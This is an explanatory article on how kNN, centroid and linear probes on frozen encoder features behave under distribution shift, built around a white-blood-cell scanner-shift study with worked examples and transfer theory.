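# Probes for estimating how frozen representations transfer under distribution shift

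## What does a probe on a frozen representation measure when the data shift?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a feature vector, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. Companies and research groups pretrain encoders on very large collections of data, and other people then reuse them for tasks the developers never planned for. Reusing or evaluating an encoder takes the least computation when its weights are left unchanged. The user runs some labelled examples through the network once, stores the resulting vectors, known together as the frozen representation, and puts a simple classifier, called a probe, on top. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe gives a new input the most common label among the k most similar stored vectors. A centroid probe picks the class whose average vector is closest. A linear probe computes a weighted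 sum of the features, using weights fitted to the labels; a fitted part like this is also called a head.

Probing became standard practice along with self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled data by solving an artificial task such as filling in hidden patches of an image. This training produces no classifier, so researchers needed an agreed way to compare encoders. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) lists kNN, linear and full fine-tuning evaluation as the three main protocols, in rising order of complexity; fine-tuning trains the encoder's own weights together with the head. It traces linear probing to papers by Zhang and colleagues from 2016 and 2017, and attributes the method's popularity partly to the fact that a linear classifier can do little on its own, so a good score has to come mostly from the features. The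 kNN probe takes even less work, since it needs no training and has few settings to tune. Fine-tuning returned as the main evaluation method in 2022 with the masked autoencoder, whose developers argued that linear-probe scores do not correlate with fine-tuning and transfer performance. Most later masked-image work also adopted fine-tuning.

These protocols usually take the labelled examples and the test examples from the same dataset, very often ImageNet. According to Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, kNN assumes that similar inputs lie close together in feature space, and linear probing assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes. Both assumptions can hold on one dataset and fail on another.

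### Blood cells from two scanners

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe on each of 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells. Their source data, the labelled data on which the probe is fitted, were 10,298 images from a public collection that Acevedo and colleagues made with one analyser, the CellaVision DM96. They then applied the probes unchanged to the target data, the shifted data on which performance matters. These were images from MLL23, a collection that the Munich Leukemia Laboratory made with a different scanner, the Metafer.

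Every encoder had a macro-F1 score between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out source images. On MLL23, scores ranged from 0.386 for a small version of CLIP, a general image-and-text encoder, to 0.704 for RedDino, an encoder built mainly for red blood cells. Macro-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each cell type, averaged over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

The words source and target refer to the probe's labels, not to the encoder's pretraining data. DinoBloom, a family of blood-cell encoders, was pretrained on images from the target dataset, MLL23, but not on any from the source dataset, Acevedo. The probe's labels all came from the Acevedo scanner, and the large version of DinoBloom still fell from 0.997 on Acevedo to 0.552 on MLL23.

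### Four kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between source and target, while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. In medical imaging the usual example is a new scanner, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names different acquisition devices as a common cause. However, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call a change of scanner acquisition shift, because it changes how the image records the anatomy. In their scheme, covariate shift corresponds to a change in the patients themselves, such as their ages or diets.

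The disagreement has some bearing on probes, because a probe takes the encoder's output as its input, not x. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows, by example and by theory, that covariate shift in the inputs may no longer be covariate shift after a transformation that loses information, and encoders discard information by design. So a change of scanner that would not alter an expert's diagnosis may still alter the relation between features and labels. This may have happened to the lymphocytes in MLL23. With features from the middle-sized version of DinoBloom, Sharma and Tapadiva's source-fitted probe classified 57% of them as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. With features from DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image encoder, it classified 82% of the lymphocytes in the same images correctly. The features of the misclassified cells may have fallen where neutrophils lay in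 the source data, or in a region with no source data, where the probe's boundary is an extrapolation. Confusion rates alone are not enough to determine which happened.

Class-prior shift is a change in how common the classes are. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) calls it label shift and defines it as a change in p(y) while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Its example is a disease whose incidence varies between hospitals. In the blood-cell data, the share of eosinophils falls from about 30% in the Acevedo source images to 2% in the mix that Sharma and Tapadiva use to approximate the blood of a normal adult. Neutrophils make up 62% of that mix.

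Such a shift can change how encoders rank without changing what their features contain. Suppose a probe on encoder A recognises 90% of neutrophils and 50% of every other type, while a probe on encoder B recognises 60% of neutrophils and 70% of every other type. On a sample with equal numbers of all five types, accuracy is 0.58 for A and 0.68 for B. On the normal-blood mix, it is 0.75 for A and 0.64 for B. F1 scores also depend on the class mix, because precision does. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) treats this as a widespread threat to published comparisons in medical imaging.

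A change in the relation between features and labels, often called concept shift, means that p(y|x) itself differs, so the same image gets a different label at the new site. A long-standing example from blood-cell counting is the band neutrophil, a slightly immature cell whose nucleus has not yet divided into clear segments. *The band count imprecision* (Radišić Biljak, Jureša et al., 2024) reports counts by all the staff who read smears in seven Croatian hospital laboratories. Each person counted 100 cells, and each laboratory used its own smear. In one laboratory, seven people's band counts for the same smear ranged from 12 to 59. The laboratories had no uniform criteria for what a band is. A 2015 international recommendation is to count bands as segmented neutrophils, and when the researchers added the two types together, most of the disagreement disappeared. MLL23 keeps bands and segmented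 neutrophils as separate classes. In a laboratory that follows the recommendation, a probe trained on MLL23's labels would be marked wrong for classifying cells as bands, however good the encoder.

The label set can also change. *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images* describes the Acevedo collection, which has eight groups of cells, one of them platelets. MLL23 has 18 classes, as described in *A large expert-annotated single-cell peripheral blood dataset for hematological disease diagnostics* (Shetab Boushehri, Kazeminia and colleagues, 2025). Its largest class, with 8,606 images, is the myeloblast, an immature cell that has no counterpart among Acevedo's eight groups. A probe fitted on Acevedo cannot output "myeloblast", so it will give each of these cells another label. *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation by Mitigating Common-Class Bias* (2024) calls this the open-partial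 case, where the two label sets overlap and neither contains the other.

Real datasets rarely differ in only one way. The Acevedo dataset contains normal blood cells, while MLL23 comes from a reference laboratory for leukaemia, so the two differ in patients and laboratory as well as in scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva removed the difference in label sets by keeping only the five cell types that all their datasets share, and reduced much of the difference in class priors by testing on class-balanced samples. They call the remaining shift "scanner-associated", which is about as strong a claim as the design supports.

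### Three quantities that go by the name of transfer

Someone who reports that an encoder transfers well may have measured any of three things, and each of them bears on a different decision.

One quantity is the target accuracy of a source-fitted head. The user fits the head on source labels, fixes it, and tests it on target data; the 0.704 and 0.386 above are examples. This accuracy is useful to a hospital that has a working classifier and a new scanner, and wants to know whether it can keep using the classifier without collecting new labels. It depends on both the encoder and the head, so a low value does not by itself show that the encoder is at fault.

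To measure the target accuracy of a target-fitted head, the user labels some target data, fits a new head on them, and tests it on other target data. The hospital can use the result to decide whether to label target data or instead fine-tune the encoder or look for another one. The new head can score well even when the source-fitted head scores very poorly, because the features may separate the cell types well along directions that the old head does not use.

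Someone who must choose one of many encoders with only source labels needs to know how the encoders rank on target data. Rank transfer is the extent to which the order by source score matches the order by target score. It does not depend on how high the scores are. If all 15 encoders each lost 40 points, the source ranking would still match the target ranking perfectly, though even the best encoder might be disappointing. Papers measure target order with either source-fitted or target-fitted heads, and do not always make clear which.

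Marks and colleagues' results are easy to confuse with Sharma and Tapadiva's because both compare rankings of encoders across datasets and discuss out-of-domain performance. Marks and colleagues, who compare 26 encoders, fit new heads on each new dataset, so their correlations concern whether ImageNet scores predict which encoder will be best once the new data have been labelled. Sharma and Tapadiva's correlations concern which encoder will be best when the new data are not labelled. A high correlation in one paper would therefore not contradict a low one in the other.

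Detecting unusual inputs is different from measuring transfer. A detector flags images that are unlike the source data, but the probe may still label many of them correctly. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes methods for changed label sets, which are partly detection methods because they add a step that rejects unknown classes. The blood-cell study shows that detection can be of little help in choosing an encoder. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear classifiers on features from each of 11 encoders to identify which of four datasets an image came from, with equal numbers of each cell type from every dataset. The classifiers were 99.0% to 100% accurate for every encoder, compared with 25% by chance, so even the robust encoders' features clearly contain information about the scanner. The small differences in accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much performance each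 encoder lost under shift.

### Rank correlation and selection regret

The usual measure of rank transfer is the Spearman correlation, written ρ. One ranks the n encoders by source score and again by target score, takes for each encoder the difference d between its two ranks, and, provided there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Take five encoders:

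| Encoder | Source rank | Target rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The source winner, A, is not the best encoder on target data, even though most people would call this a strong correlation. ρ can also be low when the source winner is the best choice. If A had stayed first and the other four had reversed their order, the squares would add up to 20 and ρ would be 0.

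Someone who will use only one encoder therefore also needs to know the selection regret, which is the target accuracy of the best encoder on target data minus the target accuracy of the encoder that won on source data. In the table, regret depends on differences in accuracy that do not affect ρ. If B reaches 0.70 on target data and A reaches 0.69, choosing A loses one percentage point of accuracy. If A reaches only 0.55, choosing it loses fifteen points, although ρ is 0.8 in both cases.

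Sharma and Tapadiva report both measures for linear probes fitted on Acevedo. DinoBloom-L had the highest source score and was also the best encoder on the closest of their three targets, a dataset from a Munich university hospital, where ρ was 0.62 and the regret zero. On Raabin, a collection of smartphone photographs taken through a microscope, ρ was 0.43 and the regret 0.064. On MLL23, where DinoBloom-L came tenth of 15, ρ was 0.27 and the regret 0.151. With only 15 encoders, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.52 to differ significantly from zero in a conventional two-sided test, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.43 is weak evidence of a real difference. The regret on MLL23 is more certain, since resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.134 to 0.168 for the difference between RedDino and DinoBloom-L.

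The source scores behind that high-regret choice were very close, with DinoBloom-L ahead of RedDino by 0.003 on the held-out source images. If the scores were plain accuracy, that would be about nine of some 3,100 images. Regret also depends on which encoders are compared. Without RedDino, the best encoder on MLL23 would have been the small version of DinoBloom, at 0.671, and choosing DinoBloom-L would have given a regret of 0.119.

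## How do the three main probes work, and why do they disagree on shifted data?

The blood-cell scores above all came from linear probes. A different kind of probe could have ranked the encoders differently on the same stored vectors, because each kind uses its own rule to turn vectors into labels, and a shift that makes one rule inaccurate may hardly affect another. In the formulas below, z is the feature vector of one input, d is the number of entries in z, and n is the number of labeled source examples.

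### The k-nearest-neighbour probe

A kNN probe keeps the n source vectors and their labels in what practitioners call a bank, and compares each new input with every vector in it. With two classes, 0 and 1, the vote of the k nearest neighbours is an average of labels,

η̂(z) = (1/k) · (y₍₁₎ + … + y₍ₖ₎),

where y₍ᵢ₎ is the label of the i-th nearest neighbour. The prediction is class 1 if the average is at least ½. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, analyse the classifier in this form. For encoder features, similarity usually means cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after dividing each by its length.

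In a plain vote, all k neighbours count equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaNPC*, weight each neighbour's vote by its cosine similarity s to the test point and choose the class with the largest sum. Weighting by exp(s/τ), with a small positive temperature τ, favours the closest neighbours more strongly. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses this version with k = 50 and τ = 0.1 and describes it as standard.

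The weighting can change the prediction. Suppose k is 5 and a cell's nearest neighbours are two neutrophils, with similarities 0.95 and 0.93, and three lymphocytes, with similarities 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. A plain vote predicts lymphocyte by three to two. Cosine weights also predict lymphocyte, by 2.37 to 1.88. With weights of exp(s/τ) and τ = 0.1, the prediction becomes neutrophil, because the two neutrophils together have about three times the weight of the three lymphocytes.

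With k = 1, a single mislabelled example in the bank can decide a prediction. A large k averages out such errors but includes less similar examples, and it can make a rare class impossible to predict. For example, if one class in a two-class bank has only 30 examples, an unweighted vote with k = 100 can never predict that class.

The nearest-neighbour probe needs more computation and memory at test time than the other two. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), which proposes a self-supervised training method, uses all 1.28 million ImageNet training images as its bank, with 512 features per image. An exact search then takes about 656 million multiplications per test image, whereas a linear or centroid probe for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about half a million. Faster search methods help a good deal. Zhang and colleagues used the search library Faiss and measured about 22 milliseconds per image with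 an ImageNet bank. They reported 2.44 GB of extra memory, or 2,048 bytes per image. That allows only one byte for each of the 2,048 features a ResNet-50 encoder produces, and ordinary four-byte numbers would need nearly 10 GB.

The kNN probe relies on similar inputs lying close together but makes no assumption about the overall shape of a class. A class can consist of several separate clusters, as long as the bank has examples from each.

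### The centroid probe

Write μ_c for the mean of the source vectors of class c. Expanding the squared distance from a new input to this mean shows what kind of classifier the centroid probe is:

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which mean is nearest. Choosing the nearest mean is therefore the same as choosing the class with the largest score μ_c·z − ½‖μ_c‖². This score is linear in z, so the centroid probe is a linear classifier like the linear probe, except that its weights have to equal the class means μ_c. With two classes, the boundary is perpendicular to μ₁ − μ₀ and passes through the midpoint between the two means.

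The probe needs one pass through the source data and no optimisation, and the only choice left is how to measure distance. It stores one mean vector per class, regardless of the size of the source dataset. Since each mean averages over many examples, a few bad labels have little effect.

The centroid probe assumes a good deal about the feature space. It is the best possible rule if every class is equally common and forms a single round cloud with the same spread as the others. It can fail completely on a class with two clusters. Suppose half the vectors of class A lie near (−4, 0) and half near (4, 0), while class B lies around (0, 0). Both means are then at (0, 0), so the centroid probe can do no better than chance. A linear probe also does badly, since no straight line separates the classes, but 1-NN would make almost no errors.

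### The linear probe

A linear probe also gives each class a score w_c·z + b_c, but here the weights w_c and the constants b_c come from fitting. Logistic regression turns the scores into probabilities,

p(c | z) = exp(w_c·z + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j),

and an optimiser looks for the weights that minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | z_i) + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖².

The left-hand term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct source labels. The other term penalises large weights, and the user sets its strength λ. Many software packages instead use C, an inverse of λ, so a large C means a weak penalty. In the blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva standardised each feature with its source mean and standard deviation, then used a penalised probe of this kind.

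The penalty is necessary when a linear boundary separates the source classes perfectly, which can easily happen with several hundred features. Without the penalty, doubling all the weights of such a boundary would always improve the fit, so the optimiser would never reach a minimum.

The penalty also links this probe to the centroid probe. With two equally common classes and all weights at zero, every example has probability ½, and the fit to the source labels improves fastest in the direction μ₁ − μ₀, which is the centroid direction. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the fitted direction stays close to the centroid direction. As the penalty weakens, the weights depend more on how the features vary within each class. Two results reported for a "linear probe" may therefore come from rather different classifiers if their values of λ differ.

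Fitting the probe takes many passes through the source data, but with stored vectors this still takes far less compute than training the encoder. Once fitted, the probe needs the same storage and compute as a centroid probe. It needs a linear boundary between the classes, but the classes don't have to form round clusters or have equal spreads.

### When one feature stops separating the classes

Two features are enough to show how a linear probe and a centroid probe can disagree after a shift. Suppose one feature reflects the shape of a cell's nucleus and the other the colour of its stain. On source data, two equally common classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the features are independent and Gaussian. On target data, the new scanner records colour so differently that the mean of the colour feature is 0 in both classes. The shape feature and the variances stay the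 same.

The centroid direction is (1, 1), whatever the variances. Linear discriminant analysis can stand in for the linear probe. With independent features, it divides each mean by the feature's variance, and for Gaussian classes like these, unpenalised logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) provides some evidence that the substitution is also reasonable outside textbook cases. The paper's method predicts how well a direction will transfer by comparing it with a reference direction fitted on the shifted data. On language-model activations, the method worked about equally well with a reference from logistic regression or discriminant analysis, but clearly worse with the difference of class means, which is the centroid direction.

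For weights w and a threshold at zero, accuracy in this example is

Φ( w·m / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²) ),

where m is the mean of the positive class, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of shape and colour, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction compares the distance from the average score to the threshold with the spread of the scores. Ying and colleagues use twice this fraction, as a signal-to-noise ratio, and their result requires only that the scores w·z be Gaussian within each class, which is a weaker condition than Gaussian features.

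Suppose shape has variance 1 and colour has variance 0.25. The weights of the fitted head are 1/1 = 1 for shape and 1/0.25 = 4 for colour.

- On source data, the fitted head's average score for the positive class is 1 + 4 = 5. The variance of the score is 1²·1 + 4²·0.25 = 5, so the fraction is 5/√5 = 2.24 and accuracy is 98.7%.
- On target data, colour contributes nothing to the average score, which falls to 1. The spread stays the same, so the fraction is 1/√5 = 0.45 and accuracy is 67.3%.
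- The centroid probe has an average score of 2 on source data and a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which gives a fraction of 1.79 and an accuracy of 96.3%. On target data the average score is 1, the fraction is 0.89, and accuracy is 81.4%.

If shape has variance 0.25 and colour has variance 4, the fitted weights become 4 for shape and 0.25 for colour. The same steps then give the lower half of the table.

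| Variance of shape, colour | Probe | Weights | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | Fitted head | (1, 4) | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| 1, 0.25 | Centroid | (1, 1) | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.25, 4 | Fitted head | (4, 0.25) | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.25, 4 | Centroid | (1, 1) | 83.4% | 68.6% |

The shift is the same in both halves of the table, but a different probe does better on target data in each. When colour varies little within each class, it predicts the source labels very well, so the fitted head gets 80% of its average score from it and loses all of that on the new scanner. When colour varies a lot within each class, the fitted head gives it a weight of only 0.25 and loses about 6% of its average score. The centroid probe loses half its average score in both cases.

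In this example, the fitted head's fraction on target data divided by the centroid's is exactly σ₂/σ₁, the standard deviation of colour divided by that of shape. The fitted head therefore does better than the centroid probe on target data if the feature that shifts had the higher source variance, and worse if it had the lower. Users cannot tell which case they are in from source accuracy, because the fitted head scores higher on source data in both.

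Which probe is more accurate also depends on the size of the shift. With variances of 1 and 0.25, suppose that colour keeps some of its separation, so that its class means are ±c on target data. The two probes tie at c = 0.5, with an accuracy of 91.0%. The fitted head is better above that value, and the centroid probe is better only when colour has lost more than half its separation. If colour reversed completely, with c = −1, the centroid probe would be at chance and the fitted head would be right only 9% of the time.

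A head fitted on target labels would use only shape, scoring 84.1% with the variances (1, 0.25) and 97.7% with (0.25, 4). These scores are the best possible with these two features, and the better source-fitted probe comes within three points of them in each case. Real encoders have hundreds of correlated features, and the relevant variances are along directions in feature space rather than of single features. Rescaling the features changes the centroid direction but not the decisions of an unpenalised fitted head.

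### Source examples near the target data

A kNN probe would have the same problem in the example. With unlimited source data and a suitably growing k, it approaches the best possible rule for the source data, which for these Gaussian classes is the fitted head's rule. It would therefore reach 67.3% and 97.4% on target data, while 1-NN would reach about 66% and 96%.

This happens because the relation between features and labels has changed. With variances of 1 and 0.25, 99.97% of source cells at (0, 1), where shape is neutral and the colour value is high, belong to the positive class, compared with half of target cells at the same point. More source examples would only make the probe more confident in a rule that does not hold for target cells.

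Theories of kNN under covariate shift assume that this has not happened. Write η(z) for the probability that an input with features z belongs to class 1, and let η be the same function on source and target. Kpotufe and Martinet then bound the error in the neighbours' average label by a sum of two terms:

|η̂(z) − η(z)| ≤ (label noise among the k neighbours) + (C/k) Σ_i (distance to neighbour i)^α.

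The noise term comes from the randomness of individual labels and shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The distance term comes from using neighbours that are not exactly at z. It depends on how far away they are and how quickly η can change over that distance, which C and α describe. A smaller α allows sharper changes over short distances. Raising k reduces the noise but brings in more distant neighbours.

A shift affects the distance term. If few source examples lie near a target input, even its nearest neighbour may be far away. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this with a transfer exponent γ. Draw a ball of radius r around a target input, and let P(r) and Q(r) be the shares of source and target data that fall inside. The exponent is the smallest γ for which

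P(r) ≥ constant · Q(r) · (r/D)^γ

holds for practically all target inputs and every r up to D, the diameter of the space. If γ is 0, source data cover every target region at least in some fixed proportion. If γ is 2, then halving the radius can cut the source share by a factor of four relative to the target share. If some target inputs lie where there are no source data at all, γ is infinite.

The exponent γ depends on the direction of transfer. If the source data fill a cube and the target data lie on a flat slice through it, γ is 1 and source labels are useful. If source and target are swapped, most target inputs have no source data near them and γ is infinite. In this sense, labels from a hospital with very varied images could transfer well to one with uniform images but fail to transfer in the other direction.

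With source labels only, the expected excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, falls in the more regular of their two settings at a rate of

n^(−(β+1)/(2 + d/α + γ/α)).

Here d is the dimension of the target data, and a larger β means that fewer inputs have a probability close to 50:50. If α = β = 1 and d = 10, halving the bound requires 64 times as many source examples when γ = 0 and about 360 times as many when γ = 5. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels count for about as much as 670 target labels when γ = 5. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case by using unlabelled target data, even an unlimited amount.

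Zhang and colleagues derive a related bound on the excess error of an equal-weight vote:

( (1/k)^(1/4) + (k/(c·n))^(1/d) )^(1+β), up to constants.

The number c is the fraction of a small ball around a target input that lies within the source distribution's range, so c = 1 means full coverage and c near 0 means almost none. When the relation between features and labels also changes, the bound has an extra term inside the brackets, equal to the largest difference between the source and target versions of η. This term does not shrink as n grows, which is consistent with kNN failing on the cell at (0, 1).

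The bound gives no useful guarantee at the dimensions of real encoders. With 1.28 million source examples, k = 20 and full coverage, the coverage term is 0.33 for d = 10 and 0.98 for d = 512, the dimension of the encoders in *LocaLeJEPA*. Reducing coverage to 1% raises the term to 0.52 for d = 10 but only to 0.99 for d = 512, so at 512 dimensions it barely reflects coverage. kNN probes still work on such features, which suggests that the vectors occupy a region of much lower dimension. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) derives rates that depend on intrinsic dimensions, which describe how quickly the amount of data in a ball grows with its radius. It also drops the requirement that the data lie in a bounded region, and allows target data with more extreme values than the source data.

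A fixed k is also a limitation, because the fiftieth neighbour may be close in a crowded part of feature space and far away in a sparse one. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies regression with k chosen for each input from an estimate of the local source density.

An infinite γ is probably common in practice. The blood-cell features identified each cell's dataset almost perfectly, so the source and target vectors hardly overlap. Taken literally, Kpotufe and Martinet's exponent would then imply that more source data doesn't help. Yet the better source-fitted probes still performed far above chance on MLL23.

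Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, close part of this gap. They consider a region around each target input that is small enough that the best label must be the same throughout. It is enough for source data to cover some part of that region, even if there are none immediately around the target input. They show that under certain conditions there is a classifier whose error falls to the minimum as the source sample grows. The region is larger where η is far from ½, so a typical lymphocyte can lie further from the source data than an ambiguous cell can. Their theory still requires η to be the same on both scanners, which is hard to check without target labels.

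### Displaced class means

A centroid probe uses class means rather than individual examples, so its behaviour under shift depends on where new inputs lie relative to those means. It ranks class a above class b if the score (μ_a − μ_b)·z is above a fixed threshold. If a new scanner moves a cell's vector from z to z + v, the score changes by (μ_a − μ_b)·v. This change depends only on the component of v along the line between the two means, so a displacement at right angles to that line has no effect, however large it is. In the example with shape and colour, the positive mean moves by (0, −1) and its score falls from 4 to 2.

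*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) derives a bound from displacements of this kind. It studies contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Its probe is a mean classifier, which picks the class with the largest μ_c·z. This score omits the centroid probe's constant −½‖μ_c‖², so the two probes match only if all the means have the same length. For example, with means at (1, 0) and (3, 0), the mean classifier assigns an input at (1, 0) to the class with mean (3, 0).

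They suppose that no feature vector is longer than R, and that no class mean moves by more than ε between the pretraining data and the data of the new task. Let δ_a and δ_b be the displacements of two class means. The difference between the two classes' scores for an input z then changes by z·(δ_a − δ_b). The vector δ_a − δ_b has a length of at most 2ε, so the change is at most 2Rε. The hinge and logistic losses never change by more than their argument does, and the shift can therefore add at most 2Rε to either. (The paper's final inequalities subtract this amount, which would make the guarantee better as the shift grew. This looks like a slip in the sign, as the text itself calls the term a penalty.)

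The bound is loose. If every vector has length 1 and the means move by 0.35, the penalty is 0.70, more than the logistic loss from assigning a probability of ½ to everything. The penalty also depends only on how far the means move, so it is the same for harmless and damaging displacements of the same length.

Alvandi and Rezaei's experiments suggest that the length is still informative. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the class means. They then measured how far those means moved under 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The accuracy of a classifier that kept the original means fell roughly linearly as the average movement grew. They found the same pattern when they estimated the means by clustering, without labels.

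The experiment does not quite test the theorem, because the theorem concerns a classifier that uses the new task's means and the experiment keeps the original ones. Keeping them is closer to how people use a source-fitted centroid probe, so the experiment may be more relevant in practice than the bound. However, severe corruption presumably also spreads each class out, which would lower accuracy even if the means did not move. Each comparison also follows one encoder across many corruptions, so it does not show that the movement of class means could rank different encoders.

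Part of a displacement is often common to all classes. *NEO* (2025) writes the features of a corrupted image as the original features plus three changes: a shift of the global average, a further shift for the image's class, and a remainder specific to the image. It reports that the largest changes fall in a few features, which suggests a shift that many images share. NEO re-centres the features, which removes the global part. Sharma and Tapadiva likewise found that the main measurable difference between their source and target features was in each feature's average value.

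A common shift leaves the classes as separable as before but puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.25, raising the colour value of every target cell by 1 lowers the centroid probe's accuracy from 96.3% to 90.5% and the fitted head's from 98.7% to 83.6%. Almost all the errors are then in the negative class, where the fitted head is right only 67.3% of the time. Subtracting the shift would restore both probes to their original accuracy.

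The shift is hard to estimate without labels because the global average also depends on how common each class is. If 90% of target cells belonged to the positive class, the average would be (0.8, 0.8) even if the scanner had not changed, and subtracting it would introduce an error. In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests, standardising target features with the target's own mean and standard deviation raised macro-F1 when the classes were balanced, but lowered it by 0.07 on average when the class mix was like that of normal blood.

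### Linear regressors and negative R²

Probes can also predict quantities, such as the position of an object. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average of the test data. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average has an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit, because a linear regressor can produce predictions of any size.

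An unpenalised regressor can have a strongly negative R² on shifted data because of a feature that hardly varied in the source data. Suppose a probe trained on 400 examples predicts a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and its typical error is 0.3, so R² is 0.91. One of its features has a source standard deviation of only 0.01 and no real connection with the quantity. The sampling error of that feature's weight is about 0.3/(0.01 × √400) = 1.5, so the weight could easily be 1.5 by chance. On source data, a weight of 1.5 changes predictions by about 0.015, too little to notice. But if a shift moves the feature by 2, every prediction changes by 3. The average squared error rises from 0.09 to 9.09, and R² falls to −8.1.

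A small penalty prevents this. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the total squared error. When features are independent, this multiplies each weight by ns²/(ns² + λ), where s is the feature's standard deviation. With λ = 1, the factor is about 0.04 for the nearly constant feature and almost exactly 1 for a feature with a standard deviation near 1. R² after the shift is then about 0.90 instead of −8.1, and source performance is practically the same.

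Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) report such values for a real system in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*. They trained π0, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, on a sequence of simulated tasks. They then fitted linear probes to its internal features to predict the positions of the arm's tip and the object it was handling, using ordinary least squares with no penalty on the weights. Finally, they applied the probes to versions of the same tasks with changes such as different lighting, camera angles or object layouts.

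For object position, the median R² on the altered tasks was about −1.32 with features that combine images and language, and −3.33 with features from the part of the network that produces actions. An R² of −3.33 means that the squared error was 4.33 times that of guessing the average position. The paper's plots cut off values below −1, so many of the results were worse than they appear there.

When Ruiz and colleagues fitted new probes on the altered tasks and tested them on other episodes, performance mostly recovered. They conclude that the features still contained the positions, but in a form the original probes could not read. This is plausible, although the results come from one model and one training run, and the lack of a penalty may account for some of the very low scores. Predictions can also follow the object closely and still have a negative R². If the object's position has a standard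 deviation of 5 cm and a probe is always 10 cm off in the same direction, R² is −3. Fitting a new probe corrects the constant as well as the weights, so the recovery alone does not show how much of the failure came from such an offset.

A kNN regressor cannot fail in this way because it averages the stored values of its neighbours, so its predictions never leave the range of the source labels. Its R² can still be negative, but its error is bounded. A linear classifier's error is also bounded, since at worst it mislabels every input. Extrapolation may affect its probabilities instead, because an input far beyond the source data can have a very large score for the wrong class. Sharma and Tapadiva's logistic probes were overconfident in this way. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.004 on source data to 0.35 on the three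 target datasets.

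## Which probe best predicts how encoders will rank on shifted data?

Two studies have measured how well encoder rankings from several probes carry over to other datasets, using the same encoders for each probe. Marks and colleagues (2024) fitted new heads on every target dataset and found that linear and kNN probes on ImageNet predicted the order of encoders about equally well. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) kept the heads fitted on the source data and found that the order under a 1-NN probe usually carried over to a new blood-cell dataset better than the order under a fitted linear probe.

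### New heads on every target dataset

Marks and colleagues compared 26 encoders pretrained on ImageNet with self-supervised methods published between about 2016 and 2023. Each encoder was a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16. They scored each one on ImageNet in five ways: a kNN probe with k = 20, a linear probe, and fine-tuning with 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then scored it on eleven other datasets using kNN, linear probing and fine-tuning.

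Only the encoder carried over from ImageNet. For each target dataset, the kNN bank held that dataset's training images, and the linear head was trained on that dataset's labels. This was true even for ImageNet-D, which contains paintings, sketches and other renderings of ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet head could have been used unchanged.

The ImageNet linear probe predicted the encoders' order on the target datasets with ρ = 0.85 and the kNN probe with ρ = 0.84, averaged over the datasets and the three ways of scoring them. A difference of 0.01 among 26 encoders is no reason to prefer either probe. The two were bound to predict about equally well because they ranked the encoders almost identically on ImageNet (ρ = 0.99 with normalised features).

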